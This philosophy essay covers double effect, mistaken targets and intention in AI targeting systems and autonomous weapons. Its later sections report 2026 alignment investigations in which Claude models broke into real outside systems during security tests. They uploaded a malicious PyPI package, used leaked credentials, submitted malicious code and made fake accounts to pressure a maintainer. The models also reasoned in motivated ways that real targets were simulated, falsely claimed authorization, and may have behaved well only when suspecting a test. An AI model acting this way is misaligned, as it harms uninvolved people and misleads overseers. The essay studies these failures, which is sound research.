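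None of these repairs has won general agreement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds that no clear solution to the closeness problem has emerged, and *Will the Real Closeness Problem Please Stand Up?* argues that its strongest version remains unsolved. The honest mistake is easier than Bennett's case in one respect, because Bennett's bomber knows everything relevant and describes it selectively, whereas Fred does not know the fact his description leaves out.

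### A deployer who targets nobody in particular

The operator has a particular person in view. The deployer, who approved the system beforehand, may never have heard of her. But the deployer knows that the system will wrongly flag about 1% of the people it should spare, and that each flag will lead to a strike.

There is a fair case for calling these deaths a side effect. They do not serve the deployer's purpose, and she would prefer a system that avoided them. Her certainty that some will occur does not rule this out because, as FitzPatrick points out, someone who diverts a trolley may be certain that it will kill the person on the other track.

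Lowering the threshold is a means of catching more targets. It also produces more false positives, but striking those people does not help to catch anyone, so their deaths are not a means in the way that the deaths of a terror bomber's victims are.

It still seems wrong to call the deaths of innocent people a side effect, because the deployer orders a strike on every person the system flags, including them. FitzPatrick discusses a bomber who destroys a whole area to kill one militant. The bomber cannot say he is trying to hit the militant and not the civilians, because he has chosen a weapon that cannot separate them. Destroying the area constitutes destroying the people in it, so their deaths are not a side effect. FitzPatrick still thinks terror bombing is typically worse, because the area bomber does not need the civilians to be there.

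The deployer resembles the area bomber, except that her victims are on the same list rather than in the same neighbourhood. If she orders a strike on everyone on the list, she orders strikes on the innocent people too, even though she could not name one of them. Their deaths are neither her means nor a by-product of attacking something else. At the loose setting, she is deliberately attacking a group she knows is mostly innocent.

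A bomb kills everyone in the area at once, but the deployer can call off each strike separately. This counts against her if she skips an easy check that would have cleared most of the innocent people. If she requires a check, she is no longer ordering a strike on everyone flagged. With the strict setting and the analysts' check from the earlier example, she orders 765 strikes, of which 100 hit the wrong person. Most of the people struck are then proper targets, which weakens the comparison with area bombing but does not eliminate it.

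The deployer's intention can also change as she learns more. In another of FitzPatrick's cases, a bomber plans to destroy an evacuated city so that the enemy government, watching from a distance, will think he has killed the inhabitants. At the last minute he learns that they have returned, but he bombs the city anyway. Under Quinn's definition, this is not direct agency, because the bomber has no use for the people's presence. FitzPatrick thinks their deaths are too close to the destruction of the city to be a side effect. A deployer who believes that her system rarely errs is like the bomber before he learns of the inhabitants' return. If a trial then shows that most flags are wrong, she cannot keep giving the same orders and still claim that her intention is innocent.

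Smaller harms often depend on human rules, and FitzPatrick treats such cases separately. A teacher gives a student the failing grade he deserves, knowing that under university policy anyone with that grade loses financial aid. She can plausibly say that she intended the grade and that the loss of aid was the university's doing. A fraud analyst may be in a similar position if another department's policy stops payment on every claim he marks as suspicious, but the manager who wrote that policy is not.

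### Reasonable but mistaken self-defence

People attack mistaken targets without any software, and the best-studied cases involve self-defence. Double effect may not help much with these. McMahan warns that anyone who says Bennett's bomber intends to kill may have to say the same of a defender who kills an attacker to incapacitate him. If so, the defender needs a different justification, usually that the attacker has made himself liable to harm, meaning that by his own conduct he has lost his right not to be harmed. A mistaken target may have done nothing to lose that right.

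Bolinger (2020), in *The Moral Grounds of Reasonably Mistaken Self-Defense*, compares two such mistakes. In the first, a man called Alex follows Dahlia as she walks home at night, stops when she stops and finally rushes at her in an alley. She uses her Taser on him, but he only wanted to scare her. In the second, an extraordinarily reliable source tells a dignitary that a man called Alishan is a skilled assassin who means to kill her. She knows that if this is true, she can survive only by disabling him before he attacks. When Alishan comes up to shake hands, she uses her Taser on him, but the source was wrong. Neither woman seems blameworthy, yet most people's intuition is that the dignitary seriously wrongs Alishan, while Dahlia does not wrong Alex.

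The strength of the evidence cannot explain this, because the dignitary's evidence was excellent. Bolinger explains it by asking who should bear the risk of error. If everyone used their own judgement, the people who worried least about hurting others by mistake would strike soonest and be safest. Members of groups that others find suspicious would suffer most of the mistakes. In her earlier *Reasonable Mistakes and Regulative Norms* (2017), she looks for a rule that fairly balances defenders' security against everyone else's claim to live without fear of mistaken attack.

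Her rule lets a defender act on conventional signs of aggression, such as aiming a weapon at someone, if she has made a reasonable effort to get better evidence and knows of nothing that undermines the sign. The community must publicly recognize the sign, and everyone must normally be able to avoid giving it without undue burden. Alex gave such a sign, but Alishan only offered to shake hands.

Another of Bolinger's cases is closer to automated screening. A woman is withdrawing cash in a motel lobby, in an area where statistics link muggings to Black men. Avon, a Black man, hurries in from the rain and reaches into his coat. She mistakes his wallet for a gun and uses her Taser on him. Bolinger concludes that she wronged him even if her belief was rational. He could have avoided showing the supposed sign of danger only by staying away from local cash machines or by not appearing Black, and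 nobody may demand either of him.

By this standard, most people whom a targeting system misidentifies as combatants would be wronged. The system might rely on a phone's movements or on whom someone calls, and people cannot avoid giving a sign they do not know about. An army has a strong reason to keep its criteria secret, because publishing them would tell real combatants what to avoid. A driver who speeds towards a military checkpoint, past clear warnings, differs because he has given a public sign that he could easily have avoided.

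An attacker can commit this kind of wrong without being blameworthy, since an act can be wrong relative to the facts but right relative to the evidence. Markoč (2016), in *It's Not the Thought that Counts*, thinks the fact-relative verdict is of little use in guiding action. But it can matter afterwards. According to Bolinger, many philosophers think the dignitary owes Alishan an apology and compensation, even though the dignitary could hardly have known better.

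Many also think that Alishan, or someone acting for him, may fight back. The dignitary knew, or should have known, that she might be mistaken, and on this view she made herself liable to defensive harm by taking the risk. It is less clear whether a victim may fight back when he gave a misleading sign. Bolinger holds that someone can lack a right against a mistaken attack and still be allowed to resist it, depending partly on how culpable he was for seeming dangerous. A man who follows a woman through a car park only because his car is next to hers has been merely thoughtless, so he presumably has a better claim to defend himself than Alex, who frightened Dahlia on purpose.

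The woman whose house the operator has targeted has done nothing to suggest she is a combatant. She may destroy an uncrewed drone that is about to attack her, and if the reasoning about Alishan is right, she may also use necessary and proportionate force against the people directing it. But the operator would expect a combatant to shoot at a drone, so defending herself could seem to confirm his mistake.

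### Comparing the three victims

| | Used as a means | Harmed in passing | Mistaken for a target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the attacker aim at the victim? | Yes | No | Yes |
| Does harming the victim help him? | Yes | No | No, but he thinks it does |
| Does he know the victim is innocent? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Would he be glad if the victim escaped? | No | Yes | Only if he learned the truth |

Suppose one army kills 950 combatants with bombs that also kill 9,990 people living nearby. Another army uses the screening system at its loose setting and kills the same numbers, but its 9,990 innocent victims are all false positives. If each combatant would otherwise have killed 50 people, each army saves 47,500 lives. If mistaken targets count as side effects, the two campaigns are about equally easy to justify. If mistaken targets should be treated like people used as a means, the second campaign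 needs a much stronger justification, and someone who holds that intentionally killing innocent people is always wrong may forbid it altogether.

One reason for that stricter ranking is that the attacker singles out the mistaken target and tries to make sure she dies. Another is that he counts her death as a gain when he should count it as a loss. Bennett once suggested that harming people in passing is in a way worse than using them, because they play no part in the plan and the bomber treats them as nothing. FitzPatrick answers that the bomber may have weighed their lives very seriously before going ahead. An operator who mistakes a woman for a combatant cannot have done this, because he never counted her death as a loss.

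The case for ranking the mistaken target with the factory's neighbours is that the operator does not exploit anyone's innocence and would stop if he knew the truth. Both bombers, by contrast, know that they are killing innocent people and continue. If the operator had strong evidence and checked it carefully, he may deserve less blame than the tactical bomber, even though his victim's complaint is more like that of the terror bomber's victims.

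An operator who has good reason to trust each flag can use that defence. But a deployer who chooses the loose setting and orders a strike on every flag cannot say she would stop if she knew the truth, because she already knows that about nine in ten of the people she will kill are innocent.

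## Whose aims count: the system's, the designer's or the deployer's

Suppose a company trains a system to find lost hikers in drone footage, and an army later buys it to find enemy soldiers. In both uses, the software picks out people on a hillside. It picks out a shepherd, and the army kills him. The designers can say they never meant anyone to die, and the army can say it mistook him for a soldier. Whether the system aimed at him, or had any aim at all, depends on what an aim is.

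### What it takes for a machine to have an aim

On the simplest account, a machine aims at something if it holds a description of a goal and uses that description to choose what to do, as planning programs do. *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect* (Govindarajulu and Bringsjord, 2017) discusses a classic kind of planner, which starts from a stated goal and a list of possible actions, each with its preconditions and effects, and searches for a sequence of actions that reaches the goal. We can tell what such a program intends because the goal is part of its input.

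A goal in this sense is more than an outcome the machine scores highly. Most people would value winning a million dollars, but few intend to win it, because they know how unlikely it is. The outward act doesn't reveal the goal either. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord imagine two driverless cars that must each hit either a person or a dog. Both hit the dog, but one has learned to like killing dogs, so only that car intends the dog's death. Its designers may not have wanted it to kill dogs at all. The difference between the cars matters in practice because this one will hit dogs whenever it can, even when it could avoid them.

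The screening system in the worked example has no goal of this kind, since it scores each person but doesn't compare plans. But if an army passes the flags to a drone that plans its own approach, the drone does have such a goal, and when a flag is wrong, the goal is to kill someone who is in fact innocent.

Some philosophers think an agent acts for a reason only if it treats some fact as counting in favour of the act, so pursuing a stated goal is not enough. T. M. Scanlon describes this attitude as something like a belief about what counts as a reason, while Mark Schroeder thinks the fact must strike the agent as important when it thinks about acting. If machines have no such attitudes, then on this view the drone acts for no reason, however well it plans.

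The least demanding account is the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", which holds that people may describe a complex system in terms of goals and reasons when this is the best way to predict what it will do. Gervais and Nay adopt this stance for legal purposes in *The Phantom Agent*, a 2026 article on intent in law. John Searle had argued that a computer's apparent meanings and aims come from its designers. Gervais and Nay answer that the law has never needed intent to originate in the entity itself, since courts routinely attribute intent to companies.

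Researchers tested how steadily an AI agent pursues a goal by telling it to build a web server with a login system, then disrupting the work with missing software, permission errors, port conflicts and corrupted settings. In fifty trials the agent sometimes gave up, but it never switched to a different goal, and it almost always tried a new approach instead of repeating a failed command. Courts often treat this kind of persistence as evidence of purpose.

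The experiment is good evidence of a stable goal in one kind of task, though the obstacles gave the agent little reason to prefer another goal. It does not show whether an agent can recognize the right object. A drone with the same persistence would keep pursuing a shepherd it had mistaken for a soldier, trying a new route whenever he hid.

### Killing for no reason

If machines cannot act for reasons, there may be something wrong with letting them kill even when they hit only proper targets. The philosophers Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser defended this view in 2015. They wanted an objection to autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human input, that better technology could not remove. Dombrovszki (2021), in *The Unfounded Bias Against Autonomous Weapons Systems*, examines their argument, which runs roughly as follows:

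1. Anyone who decides matters of life and death in war must act for the right reasons.
2. An autonomous weapon cannot act for reasons, so it cannot act for the right ones.
3. There is therefore something wrong with letting it decide whom to kill, even if it makes no mistakes.

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser accept that other considerations can outweigh this wrong, for example if the weapons made far fewer mistakes than soldiers do.

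Just war theory traditionally requires a state to have the right intention when it goes to war, and their premise about right reasons extends this requirement to everything soldiers do during the war. They support it with two imagined soldiers. One is a sociopath who enjoys following orders and kills without seeing anything bad in his enemies' suffering. The other is a racist who is glad of the chance to kill people he hates. Both fight for a just cause, attack only combatants and use no more force than the rules allow. They argue that anyone who still objects to sending such men to war should also object to sending machines.

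The racist is a poor comparison because he acts for a bad reason, while the machine acts for no reason. The sociopath is a closer one, but people may distrust him because they doubt that he would keep to the rules if his orders changed or nobody was watching. In the story he does obey the rules, but readers may find that hard to believe. A machine with a long record of sparing civilians might not raise the same doubt. The case supports the premise only if the sociopath would still seem objectionable to people who were certain that he would never break a rule.

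Another, more general reply is that an agent's intentions do not settle whether an act is permissible. Scanlon defends a view of this kind. Suppose the racist soldier is the only person who can stop an enemy gunner from firing on a hospital, and he will shoot out of hatred. If an act were permissible only when done for the right reasons, he should hold his fire and let the patients die. It is more plausible that he should shoot, and that his motive shows something bad about him.

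Purves, Jenkins and Strawser can answer that they are concerned more with policy than with single shots. They imagine a state that deploys racist soldiers as official policy, which most people would find alarming. But this moves the objection from the soldier to the officials who chose to send him. If the same is true of machines, the deployer's reasons matter most.

The premise that machines cannot act for reasons depends on which account of aims is right. The three philosophers defended it partly by arguing that moral judgement cannot be reduced to a list of rules, which they thought a computer would have to follow. This argument is weaker than it was in 2015, because many systems now learn from examples instead. Their better argument is that machines lack the attitudes that acting for a reason requires, since this does not depend on how programmers build them. Dombrovszki replies that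 this argument would also count against driverless cars, which may have to decide who lives in an unavoidable crash.

The argument's defenders accept its odd consequence for landmines. An ordinary mine kills whoever steps on it. A mine that could recognize combatants would spare civilians, but it would also select its victims without acting for a reason, so the objection would apply to it and not to the ordinary mine. The defenders agree that the mine that spares civilians might still be better overall. Even so, the civilians it would spare would have little reason to share the objection.

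Soldiers do not always act for the right reasons either. *Should Autonomous Weapons Need a Reason to Kill?* (2022) argues that weapons incapable of acting for the wrong reason are morally preferable to soldiers who will probably act for the right one. Whether they are preferable depends on how bad it is to kill for a wrong reason. Suppose soldiers kill for the right reasons 95% of the time and for wrong ones otherwise, and that killing for no reason is neutral. On reasons alone, the weapons are preferable only if a wrong reason is more than 19 times as bad as a right reason is good, which nobody has a way to measure. Simpson (2024), in *Autonomous weapon systems and acting for the right reasons*, rejects Purves, Jenkins and Strawser's argument as unsound.

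Error rates could easily matter more than any of this. If soldiers strike the wrong person 60 times in 1,000 and machines do so 40 times, an army that insists on soldiers accepts 20 more wrongful deaths for the sake of better reasons. If machines make more mistakes than soldiers, that is already a good case against using them. The argument from right reasons therefore matters most when soldiers and machines are about equally accurate.

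### A program that checks for double effect

A machine with a stated goal could at least follow rules about what it may intend. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord turned the doctrine of double effect into conditions that can be checked by a theorem prover, a program that derives conclusions from a set of statements. Their conditions largely match Mangan's four, except that the benefits must exceed the harms by a set margin. The two researchers also require the agent to wish it could avoid the situation, but they left this condition out of the program because it requires difficult reasoning about what might have been.

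The program starts from a set of statements, Γ, that contains what the system knows or believes about the world. A utility function, μ, gives each effect a value at each moment, positive for good effects and negative for bad ones. The program then checks four things.

1. It must be unable to prove from Γ that the agent has a duty not to perform the action.
2. It must be able to prove that the net benefit exceeds a threshold, γ. If S is the set of conditions that the action starts, E is the set that it ends, t is the time of the action and H is how far ahead the program looks, this means that

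$$\sum_{y=t+1}^{H}\left(\sum_{f\in S}\mu(f,y)-\sum_{f\in E}\mu(f,y)\right)>\gamma$$

3. It must be able to prove that the agent intends at least one good effect, and unable to prove that the agent intends any bad one.
4. It must be able to prove that no bad effect is a means to a good one. To test this, it deletes every statement that mentions the people or things involved in the bad effect. If the good effect then no longer follows, the bad effect was a means.

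Govindarajulu and Bringsjord tried the program on two trolley problems. In both, a runaway trolley is about to kill two people. In one, the agent can divert it onto a track where it will kill one person, and in the other, the agent can push one person in front of it. Each death has a value of −1, and the threshold is 0.5. The program also has a statement that the agent ought to save the two people, from which it derives that the agent intends to save them.

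Both actions pass the first three checks. For the fourth, the program removes the person who would die and tests whether the two people survive. When the agent diverts the trolley, they survive even with nobody on the other track, so the death was a side effect. Removing the person whom the agent would push leaves nothing to stop the trolley, so pushing fails the check. The proofs for both cases took just over a second in total.

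### Checking a strike on a misclassified civilian

Suppose a drone runs the same checks before it fires, and the screening system has wrongly flagged a woman as a combatant. Γ now contains the false statements that she is a combatant, that she is about to kill five people in an attack, and that a strike will prevent the attack. Γ also contains a rule against attacking civilians. The programmer has decided that a combatant's death does not count as a bad effect.

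| Check | Result for the strike |
|---|---|
| Is the strike forbidden? | Pass: nothing in Γ implies that she is a civilian |
| Is the net benefit large enough? | Pass: Γ implies that five people will live |
| Does the drone intend only good effects? | Pass: it intends to prevent the attack |
| Is a bad effect the means to a good one? | Pass: her death does not count as a bad effect |

The strike passes every check because the program tests it against the system's beliefs, some of which are false. If those beliefs were corrected, the strike would fail, because the rule against attacking civilians would apply and the strike would save nobody.

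The result depends on how the programmer values combatants' deaths. If every death had a value of −1, as in the trolley cases, the strike might fail the check on means, because the drone's plan relies on killing the woman to prevent the attack. But a strike on a real combatant would fail for the same reason, so an army that wanted the program to approve any strikes on combatants would have to give their deaths a different value.

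*AI Can Stop Mass Shootings, and More* (2021), a later paper that restates the conditions, holds that killing someone is wrong because it removes any chance of that person reaching their goals for the future. Combatants have such goals too, so on this view an army needs a further reason to treat their deaths as harmless, such as their having made themselves liable to attack. The woman has done nothing to make herself liable, but the program gives her death the same value as theirs.

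By design, the logic keeps different descriptions of the same person apart, as Anscombe did. This does not help the woman, but it avoids a contradiction by letting the program represent a drone that intends to kill her without concluding that the drone intends to kill a civilian.

If the army enters every flag as a fact of this kind, the program will approve all 10,940 strikes at the loose setting, including those on 9,990 innocent people. The army could then truthfully report that every strike had passed an automated test of double effect.

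Govindarajulu and Bringsjord acknowledge that their version cannot handle uncertainty, and they planned to add probabilities, which would help. Suppose each combatant would otherwise kill five people, and the program counts the expected deaths of innocent people as a cost. At the loose setting, a flagged person has about a 9% chance of being a combatant, so the average strike saves 0.43 lives, kills 0.91 innocent people and fails the check on benefits. At the strict setting, the chance is about 41%, so the average strike saves 2.06 lives and kills 0.59 innocent people. It passes, even though the flagged person is more likely to be innocent than not.

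The check for forbidden actions would not prevent this, because it blocks a strike only if the program can prove that the strike is forbidden. The program cannot prove that if it cannot determine whether someone is a civilian. A designer could instead require proof that the person is a combatant, which would force the army to collect better evidence than a flag.

The program must also be able to find out what the system intends. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord say this makes it impossible to verify a complete black box. People could ask such a system what it intends, but they would have to rely on its honesty.

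### When the law should treat AI conduct as intentional

Courts cannot look inside people's minds, so they infer intent from conduct. Gervais and Nay argue that intent in law is mainly a tool for deciding who is responsible for what. In one American case, a man said he had agreed to sell his farm only as a joke, but the court held him to the contract because the buyer had reasonably taken him seriously. Courts also convict companies, which have no minds, of crimes that require intent. On this approach, a court could treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for a particular purpose without deciding whether the system has a mind. Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, by contrast, describe AI programs as agents that create risks but have no intentions.

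Gervais and Nay separate three questions that people often confuse: whether an AI system is a legal person, to whom the law should attribute the intent behind its conduct and the responsibility for it, and which rules, regulators and insurance should manage the risks. They would not make AI systems legal persons. They propose five factors for deciding attribution. The table shows how these apply to a screening system that only gives scores and to a drone that plans its own pursuit.

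| Factor | Screening system | Drone |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy: does it choose its own means? | No | Yes |
| Persistence: does it adapt to obstacles and keep its goal? | No | Yes |
| Reliance: does its design lead people to trust it? | Perhaps, if analysts see only a confident score | Perhaps |
| Opacity: is it hard to reconstruct why it acted? | Often | Often |
| Context: are the stakes high or the people vulnerable? | Yes, if a flag can lead to a strike | Yes |

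The case for treating the drone's conduct as intentional is stronger. The same system could meet the standard in a claim for damages but not in a criminal trial, which Gervais and Nay see as an advantage of their approach.

None of the factors measures accuracy. Two drones could have identical entries in the table even if one nearly always finds the right person and the other nearly always finds the wrong one. The factors help a court decide whether a system's conduct was purposeful and who should answer for it, but not whether anyone took enough care to avoid mistakes.

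One objection to the proposal is that treating a system's conduct as intentional in effect makes the system a legal person. Gervais and Nay reply that the system would gain no rights and that responsibility would stay with people and companies. They cite a case against TikTok in which an appeals court treated the algorithm's recommendations as the company's own conduct. Without a rule like this, they argue, each person involved could use the system's autonomy as an excuse.

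Designers would answer for their choices about training and objectives. The lawsuit *Garcia v. Character.AI* concerns a fourteen-year-old boy who killed himself after becoming emotionally dependent on a chatbot. Nobody claimed that the chatbot had meant to harm him. At an early stage, the court let the case go ahead without deciding whether the chatbot was conscious. It looked at whether the company's design had created an unreasonable and foreseeable risk.

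Deployers would answer for where they use a system and what safeguards they provide, and the law may find intent where philosophers would not. In American tort law, which covers claims for damages, people can count as intending a harm they did not want if they were substantially certain it would follow. A deployer who orders a strike on every flag at the loose setting is practically certain that thousands of innocent people will die. A court might hesitate to apply the rule when she is certain of a number of deaths but not that any particular person will die. If it did apply the rule, she could no longer defend herself by saying she had only foreseen the deaths.

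## Telling inability from indifference

An army that kills a shepherd by mistake may say that it could not tell him from a soldier. That is a good excuse if the army would have spared him had it known who he was. If it would have fired anyway, its inability to tell the difference did not change what happened to him, and the excuse is very weak.

### Strawson on the quality of will

The British philosopher P. F. Strawson, in *Freedom and Resentment* (1962), imagines someone treading on his hand. It may hurt just as much by accident as out of contempt or malice, but he would feel a resentment at the contempt or malice that he would not feel at the accident. On his account, resentment responds to the quality of the other person's will, meaning the goodwill, ill will or indifference that their conduct shows.

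Excuses work by showing that an injury did not come from ill will or a lack of care. "I didn't see your hand" does this, and so does "someone pushed me". Strawson treats young children and people with severe mental disorders separately, because ordinary resentment towards them is out of place whatever they have done. (Whether AI systems belong in that group is a further question.)

Real ignorance does not always excuse harm. Suppose two drone operators, Ruth and Carl, each mistake a shepherd for a soldier and kill him. Ruth would have held her fire if she had known he was a shepherd. Carl would have fired anyway, because he does not care whom he kills. Ignorance therefore explains why Ruth fired but not why Carl did.

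Carl could object that nobody should blame him for what he would have done in a different situation. That is a fair objection to punishing him, since he has never knowingly killed a civilian. But he was already indifferent when he fired, and what he would have done is only evidence of that indifference.

### Supplying the missing information

The obvious test is to give an agent the information it lacked and see whether its conduct changes. At the strict setting in the worked example, the screening system wrongly flags 999 people, and an army that follows every flag kills them all. Suppose someone gives the army a reliable list of those 999 before it strikes. If it still kills 20 of them, through slips and crossed orders, the list prevents 98% of the deaths, and the army would have killed them mostly because it could not tell whom to spare. If it kills 970, the list prevents only 3%, and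 the army was probably indifferent all along.

The harm could also increase. A terror bomber who learns that a district is full of civilians has more reason to bomb it. If an agent tries harder to harm people once it knows they are innocent, harming innocent people was probably part of its plan.

The comparison needs a control, because any interruption may make an agent pause. It also needs some measure of whether the agent believed what it learned. Suppose an agent would never attack anyone it took to be innocent, but it believes the list only one time in ten. Its attacks fall by only 10%, which looks like indifference. If *b* is the probability that the agent believes the victim is innocent, *p* is its rate of attack when it believes this and *q* is its rate when it does not, the overall rate is

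$$r = bp + (1-b)q$$

If an agent is indifferent, *p* and *q* are equal, so changing its beliefs does not change *r*. If an agent spares anyone it takes to be innocent, *p* is zero, and *r* should fall steadily as *b* rises.

Good conduct can also mislead. An agent that suspects a test may behave well only because someone is watching. The information given to the agent may also create the concern the test was meant to detect, as when Carl sees a photograph of the shepherd's children and feels a pity he had not felt before.

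The test compares conduct, so it doesn't require a theory of machine intention. That makes it useful for AI systems, and researchers ran several versions of it in 2026.

### Claude models that took the internet for a simulation

Claude models, made by the AI company Anthropic, broke into real outside systems during four sets of security tests. Anthropic examined the incidents in *An Alignment Assessment of Recent Cybersecurity Incidents* (September 2026). In each test, a model had to find a secret piece of data on a practice system. The model was told it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

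In the incident that worried Anthropic most, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public repository that supplies most Python software. Fifteen outside machines installed it, and one leaked credentials that the model used to enter a security company's live database. In July, Anthropic said the models seemed to have attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. In September, it withdrew that explanation and concluded that the models had read the evidence in a biased way and pursued their tasks recklessly.

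Mythos 5 could recognize evidence of a real system, but it hardly used that ability during the incident. When Anthropic showed separate copies of the model each piece of output from the incident on its own, they judged 79% of the pieces to be signs of a real system. The model's written reasoning during the incident clearly treated only about 1% that way.

Anthropic also replayed the incidents from chosen points with different information. The table gives the share of replays in which the model kept acting against the outside system.

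| Model | Information added | Without it | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Signs that the system was real | About 45% | About 45% |
| Mythos 5 | A plain statement that the system was real | About 45% | 0% by the original route |
| Internal research model | A sentence in its own reasoning saying that the target was real | 86% | 0% |
| Opus 4.7 | A record showing that the target was an established business | 69% | 67% |
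| Opus 4.7 | A notice that access was not permitted | 69% | 23% |

With the signs of reality, Mythos 5 said that the target might be real in about 88% of replays, up from about 11%. If it had been unwilling to attack anything it described that way, the formula predicts that its attack rate would have fallen from 45% to about 6%. The rate barely changed, which suggests indifference.

Caution is warranted because a model's statements are an imperfect measure of its beliefs. Mythos 5 admitted possible real-world effects in 13% of its answers to ordinary questions, but in 27% when Anthropic described the question as a private note. "Might be real" can also mean a small chance. Still, shooting at a shape that might be a child is reckless even if it is probably a bush.

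The plain statement had a much larger effect. After reading it, Mythos 5 never uploaded the package by the original route, though in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to do so. It therefore avoided harm when the evidence left no room for doubt, but a chance of harm did not stop it. Anthropic's word, "reckless", describes this better than inability or complete indifference. The results also count against malice, since a model that wanted to hurt real people would have no reason to look for a simulated repository. Anthropic found no sign of a goal beyond the assigned task.

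The internal research model comes closer to an agent that cannot tell. In the original incident, it stopped its attack when it recognized the name of a real company. It did so in only 5.5% of replays from that point, and in none when Anthropic made the company look fictitious. A neutral sentence inserted into its reasoning raised the figure to 14%, which is why the table gives 86% as the comparison. A sentence saying that the target was real stopped it every time. (This is a stronger intervention than telling a model something, because the model has less reason to doubt what appears to be its own conclusion.)

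The model's main failure was in how it formed its belief. When Anthropic replayed the model's attempt to work out whether the internet was real, the model wrongly concluded that it was a simulation 75% of the time. Separate copies of the model judged 66% of the same evidence to be a sign that the internet was real, compared with 31% in the original reasoning. This is a convenient kind of inability, like that of a person who would rather not know. Pressure to finish the task may have contributed. When Anthropic let the model abandon the task without penalty, the model always did so within four turns of finding that its original target had shut down.

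The Opus 4.7 case shows how a tester can supply the wrong fact. The model had mistaken a real company for a fictional one with a nearly identical name. When asked, it identified the company as real 89% of the time, but 75% of the time it also claimed to have authorization. Further proof that the company was real therefore added nothing new, and the 69% hardly changed. A careless tester might have concluded that the model was indifferent. The missing fact was that nobody had given permission. A notice saying so cut the model's activity by two-thirds, and nearly all the remaining activity only read pages or data.

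Opus 4.7 could have discovered this for itself. It questioned the company's ownership or its own authorization in only 1.5% of replays, yet it always conceded that it had overstepped when Anthropic asked who exactly had authorized it. The notice also both informs the model and forbids the access, so the drop may show obedience more than concern for the company.

### Telling the model that the target is a real person

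A later experiment separated information from prohibition more clearly. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, had its own incident with Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the testers had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the usual safeguards against cyberattacks. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organizations.

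In the worst run, the model submitted malicious code to a software project and made fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, 2026) reports that this caused no real-world harm. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* quotes reasoning in which the model accepted that the website hosting the project was "genuinely real", yet it seems to have mistaken the developers for part of the exercise.

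Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, replayed this run in a simulation. During long tasks, a model works from a summary of what it has done so far. The researchers edited that summary to add up to 16 clarifications, which together made it clear that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. With all 16 in place, Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 samples. (A sample of that size cannot rule out that it would stop about one time in ten.)

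The researchers also asked the model directly about the attack. Once the summary contained about four clarifications, the model answered more often than not that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. Five other models showed a similar gap between their answers and their actions, though for some of them the gap almost disappeared when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real.

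Mythos 5 had the information, could state what followed from it and attacked at the same rate, so on a simple reading of the test it was indifferent. The most obvious defence is that it did not believe the clarifications while it was working. There is some evidence for this, because as the attack went on it said more and more often that the maintainer was simulated. But when the researchers had another model assess what Mythos 5 had learned in the meantime, the new evidence counted against a link between the maintainer and the exercise in 18 of 25 runs, and for a link in only one.

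The models' reasons were also suspiciously one-sided. Järviniemi and colleagues identified 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument in the models' answers, all concluding that the maintainer was simulated. In one, Mythos 5 argued that a responsible exercise would never require an attack on a stranger, so the maintainer could not be a stranger. This assumes that the exercise required the attack, which it did not. An agent that simply could not tell whether the maintainer was real would presumably make bad arguments for both conclusions. The researchers call the pattern "motivated reasoning" and suspect that the motive was to complete the task.

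Another possibility is inattention. People who know that a friend is allergic to nuts sometimes forget it while cooking. In its own replays, Anthropic reminded Mythos 5 that only the systems named in its task were in scope. The model stopped 90% of the time when the reminder came right before its next action, but only 40% of the time when three turns of its own work came in between. This fading would help explain why the model answered direct questions well and then carried on. But inattention is a weak excuse, because anyone who forgets within minutes that they are attacking a stranger is not giving the stranger much weight.

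Järviniemi and colleagues then added a section to the summary that explicitly told Mythos 5 not to attack, and the attacks fell from 25 of 25 samples to 3. The section also said that the people were real and out of scope, but earlier clarifications had already said both, so the order probably caused most of the drop. This is good evidence that the model was not set on harming the maintainer, but weaker evidence that it cared about them. Civilians would still have reason to resent an obedient soldier who spared them only when ordered to.

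Every version of the replay was a hacking exercise, so it can't establish how Mythos 5 would treat people in other kinds of work. The replay was also simulated, so a model that doubted the clarifications would have been right. That doubt probably explains little here, since Mythos 5 considered whether the results of its actions were simulated in only 9% of runs.

### Good conduct under suspicion of a test

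Järviniemi and colleagues also put eight models through 100 simulated security exercises. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outside party in 60% of runs. Only Anthropic's newer Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 never did. When Opus 5.5 held back, its reasoning was mostly that an attack would be harmful or out of scope. GPT-5.5's reasoning was mostly about practical obstacles, so it may have held back more from a lack of means than from any concern for the victims.

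It is also hard to know how much credit Opus 5.5 deserves. Newer Anthropic models suspected an alignment test far more often than Mythos 5, which raised that suspicion in only 2% of runs. This could account for some or all of the newer models' restraint. Excluding runs in which a model mentions a test would not fully solve the problem, because models do not write down everything they could infer. When the researchers asked Mythos 5 afterwards what the exercise was for, it identified an alignment test 45% of the time.

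The opposite error is also possible. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attacked in 32% of runs, but in 89% of runs it correctly wrote that the results of its actions were fabricated. Its attacks broke the rules of the exercise, but they are weaker evidence of how it would treat people it believed were real. Anthropic had the same difficulty with its own simulated exercises. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in about a third of runs, and only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated. Mythos 5 took such actions in 82% of runs.

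Carelessness in what a model takes to be a simulation still matters, because models sometimes judge real work to be simulated too. Järviniemi and colleagues cite an OpenAI estimate that its models showed awareness of being in a simulation in 0.76% of the company's internal traffic. At that rate, a model that takes care only when it thinks its surroundings are real might take none in 760 of every 100,000 real tasks.

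## Scanlon: permissibility, meaning and blame

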